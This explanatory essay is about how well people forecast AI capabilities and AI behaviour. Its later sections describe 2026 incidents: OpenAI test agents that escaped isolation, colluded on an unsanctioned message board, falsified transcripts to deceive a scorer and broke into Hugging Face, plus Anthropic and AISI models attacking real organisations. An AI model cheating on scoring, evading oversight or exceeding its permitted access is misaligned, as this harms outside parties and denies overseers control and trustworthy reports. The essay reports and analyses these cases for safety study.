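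The people who took this survey were not typical. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results for 2025 no more accurately than those who expected them later, which suggests that the group did not do well only because its members always expect fast progress.

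A forecast can also be too high. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that speed, a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. The project had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

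The 65% figure gives each category equal weight. If each prediction counts equally instead, the average is 75% and the median 84%. The result for task length depends on which version of the forecast one grades. The organisation METR measures task length by how long a programming task takes a skilled person, and tracks the length that AI systems can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the scenario's model predicted. But the AI Futures Project had published a graph that contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted. The forecasters graded their own work in each case, though they published their predictions in advance and the underlying figures afterwards.

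Annual lists of predictions give a rougher picture. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of the year-ahead forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A 48% success rate could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones, and we can't tell which these were because the forecasts didn't include probabilities.

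Most longer-term forecasts can't be graded yet. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put many such questions to a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Even so, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far less progress than the leaders of AI companies do when they talk about imminent superintelligence.

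Disagreement among the experts on the panel accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The median forecaster may be too cautious, as happened in the 2022 tournament. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

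### Forecasting what systems will do

A FrontierMath score shows how well a system can solve maths problems when asked, but not whether it would cheat, deceive its users or resist correction. Dated forecasts of such behaviour are much rarer than forecasts of benchmark scores, and few have clear results.

AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project names a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction covered only behaviour that users had not deliberately encouraged, and users had encouraged some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it. The forecasters therefore could not decide whether they had been wrong, a problem that does not arise when forecasting benchmark scores.

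*Emergent Misalignment* reported the best-known surprise about AI behaviour. Researchers took models that behaved well and trained them further on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, and it mostly disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model's apparent intention towards the user seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

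Before publishing the result, the researchers asked people to predict it, without telling them that it was surprising. Owain Evans, who led the work, recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the people in this "little survey" did not expect it, and says he knows of no theory that predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by other researchers, confirms that the participants were experts and that the survey showed the result was highly unexpected.

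A small survey about one experiment cannot establish how often experts are wrong, but it is better evidence than most stories about surprising discoveries because the respondents made their predictions before they knew the result. Someone who had always expected training to have strange side effects could claim not to be surprised. But that expectation would have been equally consistent with a model that started overusing semicolons, and a developer could not have used it to decide what to test for.

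Trying the experiment on a smaller model first might not have helped. Evans's team found that the insecure code had much less effect on weaker models, perhaps because they did not understand why hiding a security flaw from a beginner is malicious. A developer who relied on small models could have concluded that the data were harmless. Sudden breakthroughs pose the same problem, except that here the larger model shows a change in conduct instead of a new skill.

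After the insecure code result, researchers could make better guesses about similar cases and had reason to look for wider misbehaviour in them. Evans describes later work at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during fairly realistic training. That model also went on to misbehave more widely, and it tried to sabotage AI safety research.

The finding is less regular than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it in 12 openly available models, which found consistent misalignment in only two, mainly among the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of this effect arose because the answers in the examples of good and bad behaviour differed in length. After the researchers made the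 lengths equal, training could switch the models between good and bad behaviour repeatedly.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) adds that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour may misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour. Suppose that a test covers ten kinds of misbehaviour equally and that, after training, a model lies in 40% of the cases that tempt it to lie but otherwise behaves perfectly. Its overall rate is only 4%, and a developer could forecast that rate correctly without foreseeing that the model would lie so often.

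Forecasts of ability have a better record so far than forecasts of conduct. The median forecast is often close over about a year on benchmarks with a recent trend to extend, though errors of 10 to 20 points are common. Over three years, forecasters clearly underestimated progress. Forecasts of conduct have worked when researchers already knew the behaviour and measured it under nearly the same conditions, as in the extrapolation of rare failures and the earlier prediction of when models would start to exploit a flawed score. The range of these forecasts is better described by the increase in the number of queries, up to about a thousandfold, than by a number of years. In the one survey that asked experts in advance about a new kind of conduct, they did not expect the result.

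Part of the difference comes from the questions. A benchmark score must fall between 0% and 100%, and forecasters usually have earlier scores to start from. To forecast conduct, they first have to think of the possible behaviours, and they can't tell from their list whether they have missed one. The comparison also makes forecasts of ability look better than they are, because people choose benchmark questions partly because they are easy to grade.

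AI systems may be able to help people predict how another AI will behave, provided that people have reason to trust their forecasts on this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on a test made up largely of questions about future events. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes a method for training language models to answer questions about how further training would change them. The method did better than simpler ones on emergent misalignment, which researchers already knew about. Its developers have not shown that it works on cases that are truly hard to predict, partly because they know of too few examples that smaller models reproduce.

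## What deployed and tested agents did in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported attempted attacks during its own tests that month. Developers had known for years that models exploit flaws in how people score them, so the incidents help to show how useful it is to forecast the kind of behaviour correctly. None of the agents was working for customers, and the testers had switched off safeguards that the companies use in their public products.

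### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent must use one particular security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

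*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a shared internal service, where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. A few assigned work to hundreds of others.

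On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shared them. The next morning it found a way to read private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories.

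At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process killed these agents. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. We therefore can't tell where the agents would have ended up. They had found little of use at Hugging Face and might soon have stopped targeting it, but by 13 July some had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems.

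### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. Some learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified passages, all of them small tests.

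Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in obtaining credentials or infrastructure more generally. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these figures in detail. If the figures are right, the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that already had the answer and wanted to get it accepted.

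Both accounts also depend on evidence that OpenAI controlled. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, within a scope agreed beforehand, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They took no payment and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But they could not run the main model, and there was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

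### Whether "they will pursue the score" was a correct forecast

OpenAI calls reward hacking a long-standing problem that it has studied for a decade. Anyone familiar with that work could have correctly predicted the kind of behaviour that occurred, in which agents with impossible tasks looked for some other way to pass. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the actions closely fit the goal of getting a passing score.

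However, the forecast would have misled even someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night. A forecaster who knew the real scoring rule and assumed that the agents would pursue the score would have expected some quick cheating and no attack on anyone. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were wrong about how they were scored. Predicting an agent's behaviour from its goal, as Bostrom proposes, therefore also requires knowing what the agent believes. The guarantees that Bellot and colleagues derived likewise assume that the agent understands its environment.

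The forecast also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing. To learn about the scorer, the group needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's run. One agent with most of its budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. It reasoned that its chance of passing was already close to zero because its transcript showed it had seen the flag. By that reasoning it had little to lose, but this doesn't explain why it wanted to help. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate and thinks this habit carried over to agents working on unrelated tasks.

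Agents with different tasks sought the same resources, credentials and infrastructure, which looks like the convergent sub-goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the tasks were all of one kind, and nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents with very different final goals would behave alike.

The forecast's biggest gap is that it puts no limit on the harm. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a program, but breaking into another company's servers fits the forecast just as well. The agents got out of the isolated test environment that OpenAI relied on to limit the harm.

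### Warnings before the attack

Earlier events made the path less surprising. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes on the same internal service. One agent, looking for a missing file, searched Hugging Face using an access token that someone had exposed online. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity.

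On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

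OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the alert on 27 June also reached staff, and they let the test continue. To correct the agents, someone has to recognise that a warning is serious, which partly means predicting what the agents will do next.

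Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered telling a person, but none that did.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. But these causes were linked. An impossible task gave an agent a reason to explore, and persistence gave it time to find the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.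 OpenAI found these patterns afterwards, but a developer could use the same measurements to predict which runs are most likely to go wrong.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, and the agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. A developer tracking that rate during training could have extrapolated the trend.

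Extrapolating from single agents would still have missed how quickly the attack grew. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures treats each query separately, but on the message board one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

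### Agents that took the internet for a simulation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six had led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic got in touch with two of the organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

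In each case, the model's task was to find a secret hidden on a simulated network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The developers had correctly foreseen that the model would look for any route to the secret. But their bound on the outcome, that every target would be fictional, failed because the model could reach the internet.

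The three incidents involved three different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
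- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a reasonable account of how the models got online, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which in two of its four runs didn't even reason that the real company must be part of the exercise.

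### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AISI's agents against real people and organisations during a routine test. This happened between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online, one of five factors that may have contributed.

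Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's statement that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, caused no real-world harm. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended the tests.

By then, anyone testing agents on security tasks had good reason to expect this kind of behaviour. Yet Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that it was more severe than AISI had anticipated. A small trial beforehand might have missed it, because if 8% of runs go wrong, as in AISI's tests, there is about a 43% chance that none of ten runs will.

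The rate in AISI's tests was about 1,900 times Anthropic's six in 141,006, but Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's rate would be zero. AISI's rate also comes from just two challenges, in which every agent had internet access. A company can't use either figure to estimate how often its own agents will misbehave in ordinary work.

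Most collections of incidents don't allow even this comparison. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each case, and people tend to investigate the runs that surprised them, so the list can't show how often developers' expectations turn out to be right. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data.
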